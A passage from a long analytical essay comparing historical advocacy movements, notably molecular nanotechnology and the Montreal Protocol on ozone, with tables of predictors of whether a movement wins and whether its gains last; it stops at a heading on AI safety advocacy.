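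Muehlhauser found the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of preserving dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. According to a cryonicist, who may be biased, scientists who study living tissue at low temperatures called cryonicists frauds, kept them out of professional societies, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people in half a century.

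Bioethics grew fast because doctors had left the subject open to others. For most of the twentieth century the American Medical Association avoided authoritative statements on ethics. In the 1960s and 1970s heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, so theologians and philosophers took them up. When government commissions and courts needed experts, bioethicists were ready to advise them. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent only $10–20 million to bring this about.

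The conservative legal movement had no such opening, since liberals already dominated the law schools and public-interest law. Its first law firms did badly, partly because they relied on local businessmen who abandoned their principles when government action suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a harsh report on these failures for a conservative foundation. Funders then moved their money towards universities, law students and long-term intellectual work. One part of the movement, the economic analysis of law, had already been doing well. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended a training seminar run by its main organiser, Henry Manne.

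These comparisons suggest that it helps to have something ready before officials need it, and to notice when a strategy isn't working. They are weaker evidence on whether better manners would have saved molecular nanotechnology. Muehlhauser admits that doubts about feasibility may entirely explain the slow growth of both nanotechnology and cryonics. That is the simpler explanation, because a working assembler would have won over the chemists even if its inventor had been rude. Conservative lawyers had the difficult task of persuading judges, but their success didn't depend on a scientific advance.

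### Forty years later

Nobody had built an assembler or a desktop nanofactory by December 2026. Laboratories can move single atoms around on carefully prepared surfaces, and the Australian researchers have since made small quantum processors by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon. Protein design, which Drexler suggested as a first step in 1981, has gone much better. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and biologists now routinely use AI to design new proteins. But none of these methods can make large objects to order from a wide range of materials.

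The federal initiative continues, although the spending ceilings in the 2003 act ran out after 2008. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives smart bandages, water purification and heat-resistant materials as examples of nanotechnology. "Responsible development" is still one of the initiative's five goals, and much of that work concerns the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment. The Foresight Institute still exists and now supports work on AI, neuroscience and ageing as well as nanotechnology. Drexler moved to Oxford and wrote about the safety of advanced AI.

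### A danger that did not arrive

The movement failed to get the serious research programme it demanded. Its success in preventing the disaster it feared is much harder to judge, because no one ever built the machines that could have caused it. Drexler warned about what would happen once assemblers existed, so their absence doesn't refute his warning. Their absence does count against his confidence that they were coming, although *Engines of Creation* set no firm date.

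The quarrel may have helped keep assemblers from being built, but the difficulty of the chemistry was probably a bigger obstacle than American politics. If fear of grey goo made assemblers disreputable, and chemists and politicians then refused to fund them, the warning would have delayed a dangerous invention by accident. However, Japan, China and several European countries also spent heavily on nanotechnology, and none of them built an assembler. These countries are not fully independent tests, because they had largely adopted the same broad definition of nanotechnology. Still, only one ambitious government needed to try, and assemblers might have been a decisive military advantage.

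The advocates could still have been right to prepare. Whether it is worth planning for a technology that may never exist depends on how likely it is, how bad the consequences could be and what the planning costs. In 2003 nobody had a good estimate of the likelihood, and the study in the House bill was meant to supply one. Officials could have turned to other risks if the study found that the technology was at least 40 years away, while a finding that it was possible within 15 would have justified far more work on safety. Because the result could have changed their plans so much, even someone who thought Drexler was wrong had good reason to spend the $5 million.

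## Ozone protection: a technical warning that became a lasting treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that the gas in spray cans would slowly destroy the ozone layer. Like Drexler's warning about assemblers, theirs began as theory. But companies were already making the gas in enormous quantities, and scientists could measure its effects. Every country has since joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts it.

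The gas was a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC. American chemists developed CFCs around 1930 to replace poisonous refrigerants. Because CFCs don't burn and hardly react with anything, manufacturers also used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The typical amount overhead, 300 Dobson units, would make a layer only 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. CFCs destroy ozone in four steps.

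1. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so air currents carry them up to the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and frees the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

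The chlorine atom can then react with another ozone molecule. It may destroy about 100,000 of them before it ends up in a stable compound and leaves the stratosphere.

The damage is also slow to undo. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which the American weather and ocean agency NOAA hosts for the treaty's scientific panel, gives one common gas, CFC-12, a lifetime of more than 100 years. If the lifetime were exactly 100 years, 61 per cent of the gas would still be in the air fifty years after all emissions stopped (e^(−50/100)).

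### A ban on spray cans, then a lull

Molina and Rowland published their paper in *Nature* in June 1974. That September, they called for a ban on releasing CFCs. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the US government to ban CFCs from spray cans, which used more than half of the country's CFCs. Many shoppers switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. In 1975 the polish maker Johnson Wax dropped CFCs and Oregon passed the first state ban. The federal government banned nearly all CFC sprays in 1978.

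DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, argued that their link to ozone loss was unproven. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it also promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

After the ban, many Americans assumed the problem was over. The Reagan administration shelved a plan to limit the other uses of CFCs, and DuPont stopped most of its work on substitutes. Meanwhile the estimated danger was shrinking. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at roughly their current rate:

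| Report | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists measured the reactions more accurately and added other gases to their models. By 1984, ten years after the warning, a few countries had banned CFC sprays, but there was no international limit. Growth in other uses was pushing production back towards its 1974 peak. An observer could reasonably have classified the campaign as fading after a partial win.

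### The hole that the models missed

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. Existing models had forecast a global loss of a few per cent over many decades.

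The models had left out reactions on clouds. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. *Time-varying trends from Arctic ozonesonde time series in the years 1994–2022* explains that winds isolate the air over the pole in winter, and that the air gets cold enough for clouds to form. The two compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine, which destroys ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

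In 1986 some scientists still thought that changing winds or the solar cycle had caused the ozone hole. In August and September 1987 a research aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile. Its measurements showed that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose steeply, which settled the question.

Molina and Rowland had therefore identified the right cause, but no one had predicted where the worst damage would occur or how fast. Unlike Ehrlich's forecasts of famines that didn't come, the ozone forecasts of the early 1980s were wrong because they were too mild.

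### From no limits to a phase-out

In March 1985, two months before the Halley paper, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a general ban on CFC sprays, which they had largely adopted already. The European Community, whose factories had plenty of spare capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity.

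In September 1986, DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, began to support an international limit on their growth. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and won a court-supervised deadline for the EPA to decide on new American rules. DuPont therefore faced possible controls at home that its European competitors would escape. A treaty would bind those competitors too, and would create a market for substitutes that were otherwise too expensive to compete with CFCs.

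Some of Reagan's officials tried to weaken the American position in 1987. His interior secretary, Donald Hodel, was widely ridiculed for reportedly suggesting that people rely on hats and sunglasses. But Reagan backed a strong treaty, and the Senate later approved it by 83 to 0.

Negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Richer countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten more years to comply.

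These cuts were too small to solve the problem. If *S* is the amount of a gas in the air, *E* the yearly emissions and *τ* its lifetime, then the amount changes each year by

*E* − *S*/*τ*

The air held roughly 9 million tonnes of CFC-12 in the late 1980s. Because CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of 100 years, about 90,000 tonnes broke down each year, while people released more than 400,000. Emissions had to fall by over three-quarters to stop the amount from growing, so halving them would only have slowed the growth.

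In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused when three senators asked the company to honour its 1975 promise. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a large scientific review, reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere's populated latitudes as well as Antarctica. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Commercial motives are enough to explain its support for a modest treaty in 1986, but the timing of its 1988 decision suggests that the new evidence mattered too.

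The treaty's limits on CFCs for richer countries then tightened quickly.

| Agreement | Limit on CFCs |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None allowed from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None allowed from 1996 |

The treaty's procedure made its limits easier to tighten. Members can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty by an "adjustment", which binds everyone without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. By contrast, New START, a nuclear arms treaty, kept the same limits until it expired in February.

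The 1987 terms also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, then stop selling CFCs to them and stop importing their refrigerators and other goods that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out to sell CFCs would lose most of its customers as others joined.

That threat was weaker against China and India, whose home markets were potentially huge. Both refused to join until richer countries agreed in London to pay developing countries' extra costs through a new Multilateral Fund. The fund started with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This suggests the trade rules alone would not have produced a worldwide treaty, though they may have been enough for smaller countries.

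### Luck and design

A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to bargain with and inspect. Having so few producers was lucky, but it can't explain much by itself, because a few companies also make most of the world's cigarettes and they fought regulation for decades. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, while tobacco companies had no such second product.

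The availability of good substitutes for CFCs was partly luck. Spray-can makers could switch to butane and similar gases, which were cheaper. But there was no full set of substitutes on the market for refrigerators, foam and electronics in 1987, and companies had little reason to develop any until they knew limits were coming. In early 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus fruit and wood extracts. The treaty's deadlines created demand for such work, so governments should get some of the credit for the substitutes.

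The EPA estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained almost $1.4 trillion. A forecast over nearly two centuries depends heavily on its assumptions, but the treaty's benefits would exceed its costs even if the estimate of benefits were a hundred times too high. The expected gains made it easier for the United States to lead, but they didn't guarantee that other governments would agree. Britain and France also stood to gain, yet they led the resistance to deep cuts in 1987.

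The United States banned CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Satellite maps on television and in newspapers later helped the public picture the hole, but the negotiators in Montreal deliberately left it out of their calculations because scientists had not yet established its cause. The hole probably added to the pressure for a deal in 1987, but proof of damage clearly contributed more to the full phase-out that followed.

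The discovery of the ozone hole was partly luck, because British scientists had been measuring ozone at Halley since the 1950s for reasons unrelated to CFCs. It was also lucky that industry had chosen chlorine compounds. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He argued that if industry had used bromine compounds instead, the world could have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists understood what was happening.

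Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires its members to reassess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports by experts they appoint. About 230 scientists from 30 countries worked on the 2022 scientific assessment, and 74 people approved its summary line by line at a meeting in Geneva. Separate panels review the environmental effects and the available technology, so delegates who learn that a limit is too weak can also learn whether industry could meet a stricter one.

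Expert panels don't guarantee action either. Governments have had similar reports on climate change since 1990, but carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising because fossil fuels are much harder to replace. Luck made the first ozone agreement cheap enough for governments to sign. But its terms would have let CFCs keep building up in the atmosphere, so much of the ozone layer's recovery is due to the provisions for reviewing and tightening them.

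### The illegal CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for most uses. In 2018 scientists at NOAA and elsewhere reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

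Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level. According to NOAA, scientists have identified the source region of at least half of the unexpected emissions but can't tell whether all of them have stopped.

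The unexpected CFC-11 emissions seem to have done little harm because scientists caught them early. The simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* showed very little effect on ozone at first. But foam traps most of its CFC-11 and leaks it over decades, so actual production may have been about six times the rise in emissions. If so, and if production were phased out over ten years, the Antarctic ozone hole would take about two years longer to recover.

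This episode shows a weakness in relying on a small number of producers. DuPont had stopped making CFCs long before, but small factories could still make them. The treaty depends mainly on countries' own production reports. The illegal plants were missing from those reports but were detected through independent air measurements.

### The ozone layer in 2026

Fifty years after Molina and Rowland's warning, the world had almost completely met their main demand. The treaty's executive secretary said at its meeting in Kigali last month that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, estimates that the total amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third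 of the way back to its level before the ozone hole.

The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

Weather affects the size of the ozone hole, so a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and its peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes was more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles during the peak season, was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because the winds around the pole were unusually strong. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if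 ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels (NOAA, 2026).

Recovery is also uneven. Ozone is increasing in the upper stratosphere. Models predict a small recovery in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, but there is no sign of it yet. Scientists have only low confidence that total ozone outside the Antarctic has begun to recover. Part of the expected improvement will come from carbon dioxide and methane, which tend to raise ozone levels while warming the climate, so ozone and chlorine are expected to return to earlier levels at different times.

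The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that in 2006 scientists expected ozone-destroying chlorine to return to its pre-1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 they didn't expect this until 2066. The forecast changed because scientists had revised their models, and because old equipment and lawful chemical production were leaking more than they had thought.

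Much of that lawful production is for feedstocks, chemicals that factories turn into other products such as plastics. The treaty exempts them because negotiators expected only 0.5 per cent to escape and thought their use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 3.6 per cent escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At those rates, yearly emissions are roughly 19 times what a leak of 0.5 per cent would have produced in 2000. If these emissions continue, recovery at middle latitudes could slip by another seven years, to about 2073.

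Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs, do little harm to ozone, but some are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to phase them down, and almost all the members bound by the first targets have met them. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). But emissions of HFC-23 have been as much as eight times higher than expected, and countries' reports still don't match what scientists measure in the air.

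Last month, the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, or on further measures against illegal trade. If a factory in one of those regions started making CFC-11 again, scientists might see the global total rise without knowing where the gas was coming from.

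## What separates the movements that lasted from those that did not

Four of the seven historical movements won their main demands, but only British antislavery and ozone protection kept their gains without a reversal or a change of purpose.

| Movement | Demand | Elite support | Cost to opponents | Forecasts | Institutions built | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British antislavery | End the slave trade, then slavery | Party leaders and MPs | High, but slaveholders got £20 million | False: slavery would wither without the trade | Laws, treaties, naval patrols | Faded, revived, won and lasted |
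| American temperance | Ban alcohol | Employers and rich donors, some of whom defected | A whole industry, without compensation | Mostly false: less crime, poverty and disease | Constitutional amendment, weak enforcement bureau | Won, then reversed |
| Technocracy | Replace money and elections with rule by engineers | Columbia University, briefly | Total for banks, companies and politicians | Undated and unfulfilled: the price system would collapse | Its own small organisation | Faded |
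| Population control | Fewer births | Presidents, foundations, the UN | Low for organised opponents, high for the poor | False: mass famine in the 1970s | UN fund, national programmes | Won, then redirected |
| Nuclear freeze | Halt nuclear weapons on both sides | Senators, churches and unions, but not the president | Most of Reagan's new weapons | False: cuts would need a freeze first | One merged peace group | Faded; governments later cut arsenals |
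| Molecular nanotechnology | Research on assemblers, with early planning | A few interested politicians | Almost none | Unfulfilled: assemblers were coming | A small institute | Others took the name and the money |
| Ozone protection | End CFC emissions | Reagan's government, later DuPont | Low: 2% of DuPont's revenue | Right about the cause, too mild about the damage | Treaty, expert panels, fund | Won and lasted |

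### What seven chosen cases can show

A condition is necessary for winning if no movement wins without it, and sufficient if every movement that has it wins. One counterexample refutes either claim, so seven cases are enough to refute some of these claims. But the cases differ in too many ways to show how much a condition adds to a movement's chances.

The evidence on lasting is thinner than the evidence on winning, because only four of the movements won something they could later lose. Suppose someone tries eight predictors that have nothing to do with lasting, each as likely to be present as absent in any case. The chance that a particular predictor sorts all four cases correctly is 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one of the eight does so is

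1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 0.40

A perfect fit among four cases is therefore weak evidence unless studies of other movements agree with it.

### A comparison of about ten movements

One remedy is to score more movements on the same scales. Harris (2021) did this in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* for the Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies how societies widen their moral concern. Harris compared about ten movements, including antislavery, environmentalism, children's rights, prisoners' rights, Fair Trade, and the campaigns against abortion and the death penalty. Each movement's success score was the average of four parts: change in institutions, change in people's behaviour, change in public opinion, and acceptance by the institutions it targeted. Harris also roughly estimated how each movement had divided its resources among tactics.

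Harris then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the movements on two measures and ignore the distances between them. If no two movements tie, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of movements and *d* is the difference between a movement's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and exactly opposite orders give −1. With ten movements, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.65 in either direction to pass the usual 5 per cent test, so the method will miss many real but moderate relationships. For that reason Harris reads nothing into the correlations that failed the test.

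The more successful movements spent a larger share of their resources on education and changing attitudes, and a smaller share on pressuring companies or negotiating with them. These results do not show that the tactics made the difference, because a movement's tactics depend partly on the problem it is trying to solve, and some problems are harder than others. Fair Trade wanted companies to pay farmers more, so it had to deal with companies, whereas the abolitionists needed an act of Parliament.

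Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. Harris scored 43 measures, which form 903 possible pairs. Testing every pair would produce about 45 "significant" correlations even if none were related. Harris did not test them all, and left out some significant results that seemed especially misleading. That was reasonable, but one person assigned the scores, knew how each movement had ended, and decided which correlations to believe. Harris treats the statistics as an aid to thinking and relies at least as much on comparing the histories.

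One conclusion from the histories is that change is more likely if credible professionals take up a cause before the campaign goes to the wider public. Harris's examples include the British abolition committee, described as led by MPs. But none of its twelve founders sat in Parliament, and mass petitioning began within a year, so this example is weaker evidence than that description suggests.

Lessons from one movement may also fail in the next. In *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, Harris (2021) says the institute's study of the anti-abortion movement suggested allying with the leaders of a well-organised group, even if its ordinary members were unconvinced. Its next study, of the campaign against the death penalty, found that alliances with religious leaders may bring little support from anyone. Harris also notes that Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion,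 claimed in 2019 that successful civil resistance takes three to six months. The group's precedents included the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement, whose members were campaigning for their own rights. After about three years of protest on behalf of the climate, Extinction Rebellion had arguably achieved one of its three goals.

### Elite support

People in power can introduce a bill, pay for a campaign and keep a proposal alive when the public loses interest. All four movements that won had such people, which fits the claim that elite support is necessary. But that claim is hard to refute, because almost any movement that historians remember had some prominent backer. Elite support is not sufficient, since the freeze had senators, the main churches and the national union federation, and still lost. Its allies could pass a resolution in the House, but only the president could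 negotiate with Moscow.

Allies inside government may also need a campaign outside it. Harris cites a study by Sarah Soule and Susan Olzak of states' decisions between 1972 and 1982 on whether to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution. They found that elite allies mattered little unless organisations were also campaigning for the amendment. British antislavery fits this only partly. Wilberforce kept losing in the years when the local committees had stopped meeting, but he won in 1807 without another large petition drive.

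Elite support is a poorer guide to what happens after a movement wins. Population control probably had the steadiest elite backing of the seven movements, and its backers helped lead it into forced sterilisation. By contrast, some of the rich men who had approved of Prohibition later paid for the campaign to repeal it.

### Failed forecasts

A movement can win and last even when its forecasts are wrong. The abolitionists were wrong about how slavery would end, and population campaigners were wrong about famine, but both movements kept their influence for decades. A failed forecast still reduces trust in a movement and removes the reason for any demand that rested on the forecast alone. Accurate forecasting also does not guarantee steady progress. The ozone campaign stalled in the early 1980s while scientists were lowering their estimates of a danger that turned out to be worse than they had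 thought.

False forecasts did the least harm to movements that had other reasons for their demands. The abolitionists and the population campaigners had such reasons, but the Technocrats relied on their forecasts alone.

Temperance had churches, a moral argument and a constitutional amendment, but its broken promises still hurt it. This was probably because prohibitionists had argued for the law by promising practical benefits, and voters could see the results in their own towns. Indian voters reacted similarly to the sterilisation drive by voting out the government that had ordered it. A movement can survive being wrong more easily if the people harmed by its mistakes can't vote, so survival is not proof of merit.

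### What opponents stand to lose

A company may settle if it expects lower profits, but it will spend whatever it has on resisting if it expects to be put out of business. Consistent with this, the groups in Gamson's study that sought to displace their opponents usually failed, and the finding survived most of the reanalyses. This is only a tendency, since abolition and Prohibition each outlawed an entire line of business and became law, while the nuclear freeze proposal, which asked only for a halt, did not.

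Both movements whose wins lasted started with a smaller goal than they eventually achieved. The abolitionists began with the slave trade, and the ozone campaigners began with spray cans. According to Harris, campaigns against slavery and the death penalty first won in places that did not regularly use the practice. Going straight for abolition may be risky. Several American states abolished the death penalty early in the twentieth century and then restored it. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as the states then applied it, which provoked a backlash, and four years later it allowed executions under new laws. But starting small is not enough to make a win last. The prohibitionists worked state by state for decades before they amended the Constitution, and their amendment was still repealed.

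Having few opponents predicts little by itself, since the few tobacco companies fought regulation for a long time. How united the opponents are seems to matter more. In all three victories over a strong industry, part of the industry expected to gain from the new rules or escape them: planters in the old British colonies, some American brewers, and DuPont.

Research outside the seven cases offers some support for this. Giugni found in 1998 that few scholars had studied movements' opponents, but described research on American farm workers that attributed their success partly to divisions among the political elite. The pattern is easy to exaggerate, however, because a historian can find some disagreement in any large industry, and opponents may divide because they already expect to lose.

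People and companies give something up more readily when they have a substitute. Spray-can makers could switch to cheaper gases, and drinkers who gave up legal beer could switch to illegal spirits, though prohibitionists wanted them to stop drinking. Harris adds that companies are more likely to yield to pressure over a product that brings in only a small share of their profits, which was true of CFCs but not of slavery. West Indian planters had no equally cheap source of labour, so Parliament paid them compensation. A reform can therefore succeed without a good substitute if someone is willing to pay.

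### Institutions, organisers and officials

Institutionalisation helps a win last by shifting the work of mobilising from the movement's supporters to its opponents. As Amenta and colleagues explain, a policy that a bureaucracy enforces keeps providing benefits until somebody acts to stop it. The naval patrols, the ozone treaty and the UN population fund all worked this way.

Prohibition was repealed, although few laws have been harder to repeal. Unlike the three wins that survived, it had no powerful and respectable group that gained from keeping it. Planters wanted the navy to stop other countries' slave ships, the makers of CFC substitutes wanted CFCs banned, and family-planning agencies wanted their budgets renewed. Bootleggers gained a great deal from Prohibition, but they could hardly lobby Congress openly to keep it.

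An organisation can survive for decades without getting what it asked for, as Technocracy Incorporated and the Foresight Institute did. Still, Gamson found that bureaucratic and centralised groups won more often, and the Anti-Saloon League is a good example. A permanent staff can track votes, raise money between crises and send the same message to every district.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued almost the opposite in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). Poor people have little money and few connections, but they can refuse to work, pay rent or keep the peace, and officials make concessions to restore order. Organisers who use such moments to recruit members and elect committees use energy that could have gone into more disruption. Officials may welcome the new organisation, but they lose interest in it once the unrest ends.

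The evidence that disruption wins concessions is mixed. Massad argues in *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* that strikes were rare when the Roosevelt administration conceded the right to form unions in Section 7a of a 1933 law. Giugni reviews many tests of a related claim, that American governments expanded welfare in response to the riots of the 1960s. One comparison of states found that welfare rolls grew more where there were more riots, but another study found that cities responded mostly by spending more on controlling and punishing rioters.

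Piven and Cloward were also writing about people who had few other means of pressure, while most of the seven movements had many. The revolts of enslaved people are therefore the best test among these cases. The revolt in Saint-Domingue won abolition from France, and Napoleon later withdrew it, much as Piven and Cloward would expect. But he failed where the former slaves had an army, which is a highly organised force. Disruption may therefore be better at winning concessions than at keeping them.

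The German-born sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that large organisations come to serve their leaders. Such organisations need full-time officials, who learn to run the finances, newspapers and meetings until ordinary members can't manage without them. The officials' pay and standing then depend on the organisation, so they avoid anything that might endanger it. His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which voted in 1914 to fund a war of the kind it had long promised to oppose.

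Michels's law is not universal, since the British abolition committee dissolved in 1807 once it had won. But that committee was small, and its members were volunteers with no salaries to protect. The mechanism Michels described should be stronger in an organisation with a steady income, and stronger still if that income comes from the companies the organisation is supposed to restrain.

### Fair Trade

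The Fair Trade movement, which seeks better prices and conditions for farmers and workers in poor countries, gained an income of that kind. For years its supporters sold mostly handicrafts through their own shops, and by the late 1980s growth was slowing. In 1988 Dutch activists and Mexican coffee growers created a label for goods that ordinary supermarkets could sell. *Social Movement Lessons from the Fair Trade Movement* (Harris, 2021) reports that sales under the main international scheme rose from €0.8 billion in 2004 to €9.8 billion in 2018.

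Large companies were essential to that growth, and they got easier terms. After activists threatened Starbucks with a boycott, the American certifier, TransFair USA, gave the company its seal in 2000, although only 1 per cent of the coffee Starbucks bought met the standards and TransFair's informal minimum had been 5 per cent. Starbucks later raised its share to over 10 per cent and eventually accounted for about a third of American Fair Trade imports. In 2011 the certifier, by then called Fair Trade USA, left the international body, apparently because it wanted lower standards that would appeal to more big companies. Its products made up an estimated 90 per cent of the American Fair Trade market at the time.

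Certifiers collect licence fees from the companies that use their labels, so a strict certifier risks losing income. Shoppers can't easily tell one ethical label from another, and a company that finds one too demanding can pick a cheaper one. Jaffee (2012) argues that movements that rely on labels are co-opted mainly through the weakening of standards.

Fair Trade was partly captured. Nobody took over the whole movement, and the international body gave producers more seats on its board after the split. Harris thinks the move into supermarkets probably helped producers in the short term, but is much less sure about the long term. Certified goods were still worth less than 1 per cent of international trade in 2018.

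Large companies also joined the ozone effort, but in that case the standards became stricter. Governments set the limits on CFCs and applied them to every producer in a member country, and scientists could measure the results in the atmosphere. DuPont could not switch to a weaker treaty the way Starbucks could switch to another label. This suggests that cooperation with industry is most dangerous when companies can choose and fund their own regulator.

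### Factions, rivals and crises

Internal quarrels waste a movement's effort and let officials choose whom to treat as its spokesmen. Technocracy's rival committees fit that account, as does Gamson's finding that united groups did better. But in 1830 women's societies threatened to withhold money from the British antislavery society, and this pushed it towards the demand that Parliament granted three years later. A split over how much to ask for may do less harm than a split over who is in charge, though two examples can't establish that.

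A government can also weaken a movement by offering an easier response to the same fear. The New Deal did this to Technocracy, and Reagan's arms talks and missile defence plan did it to the nuclear freeze campaign. British antislavery survived two such offers, in 1792 and 1823, partly because the second visibly failed. The freeze campaign could not benefit from a similar failure, because it had lost its support long before anyone could show whether missile defence would work.

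Goldstone thought that national crises decided most of Gamson's cases, and wars did help pass the British act of 1806 and the Eighteenth Amendment. The Depression later helped repeal the amendment. Crises make change more likely but don't favour reformers in particular, so they most help whoever has a proposal ready.

### Winning and lasting

These are the predictors of winning, from the best supported to the worst.

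| Predictor of winning | Main evidence | Main difficulty | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited goals | Gamson's groups and most reanalyses | Abolition and Prohibition won without them | Moderate |
| Allies with power over the decision | Steedly and Foley; all four winners | Powerful people may join a cause that is already winning | Moderate |
| A crisis | Goldstone; two wartime laws | Other reanalyses put more weight on the group | Disputed |
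| Strong organisation | Gamson; the Anti-Saloon League | Piven and Cloward; Goldstone | Disputed |
| No factions | Gamson and two reanalyses | Losing may cause the split | Weak to moderate |
| Divided opponents | Three fights with industry; farm workers | Easy to find in hindsight | Weak |
| Cheap substitutes | Ozone; Harris on small product lines | Slavery had none | Weak |
| Accurate forecasts | Ozone, in part | Antislavery and population control won without them | Very weak |

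For lasting, the list is shorter and mostly weaker.

| Predictor of lasting | Main evidence | Main difficulty | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a law passed at all | Freitas-Groff's 800 state policies | Most had no determined opponents | Strong for ordinary laws |
| A powerful group that gains from the law | Fits all four winners | Found by looking at those four | Weak to moderate |
| Rules that officials can adjust | Ozone; Prohibition's ban on weak beer | The same flexibility can weaken a law | Weak |
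| Continued elite support | Prohibition's defectors | The Depression may have mattered more | Weak |
| Grounds other than a forecast | Antislavery and population control | Temperance had them too | Weak |

Some choices help a movement win but make its victory less likely to last. The Anti-Saloon League's refusal to compromise kept its supporters united, but left it without allies in the alcohol industry when the public turned against Prohibition. Compensating slaveholders was expensive and unjust, but nobody with any power tried to bring slavery back.

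## AI safety advocacy up to December 2026

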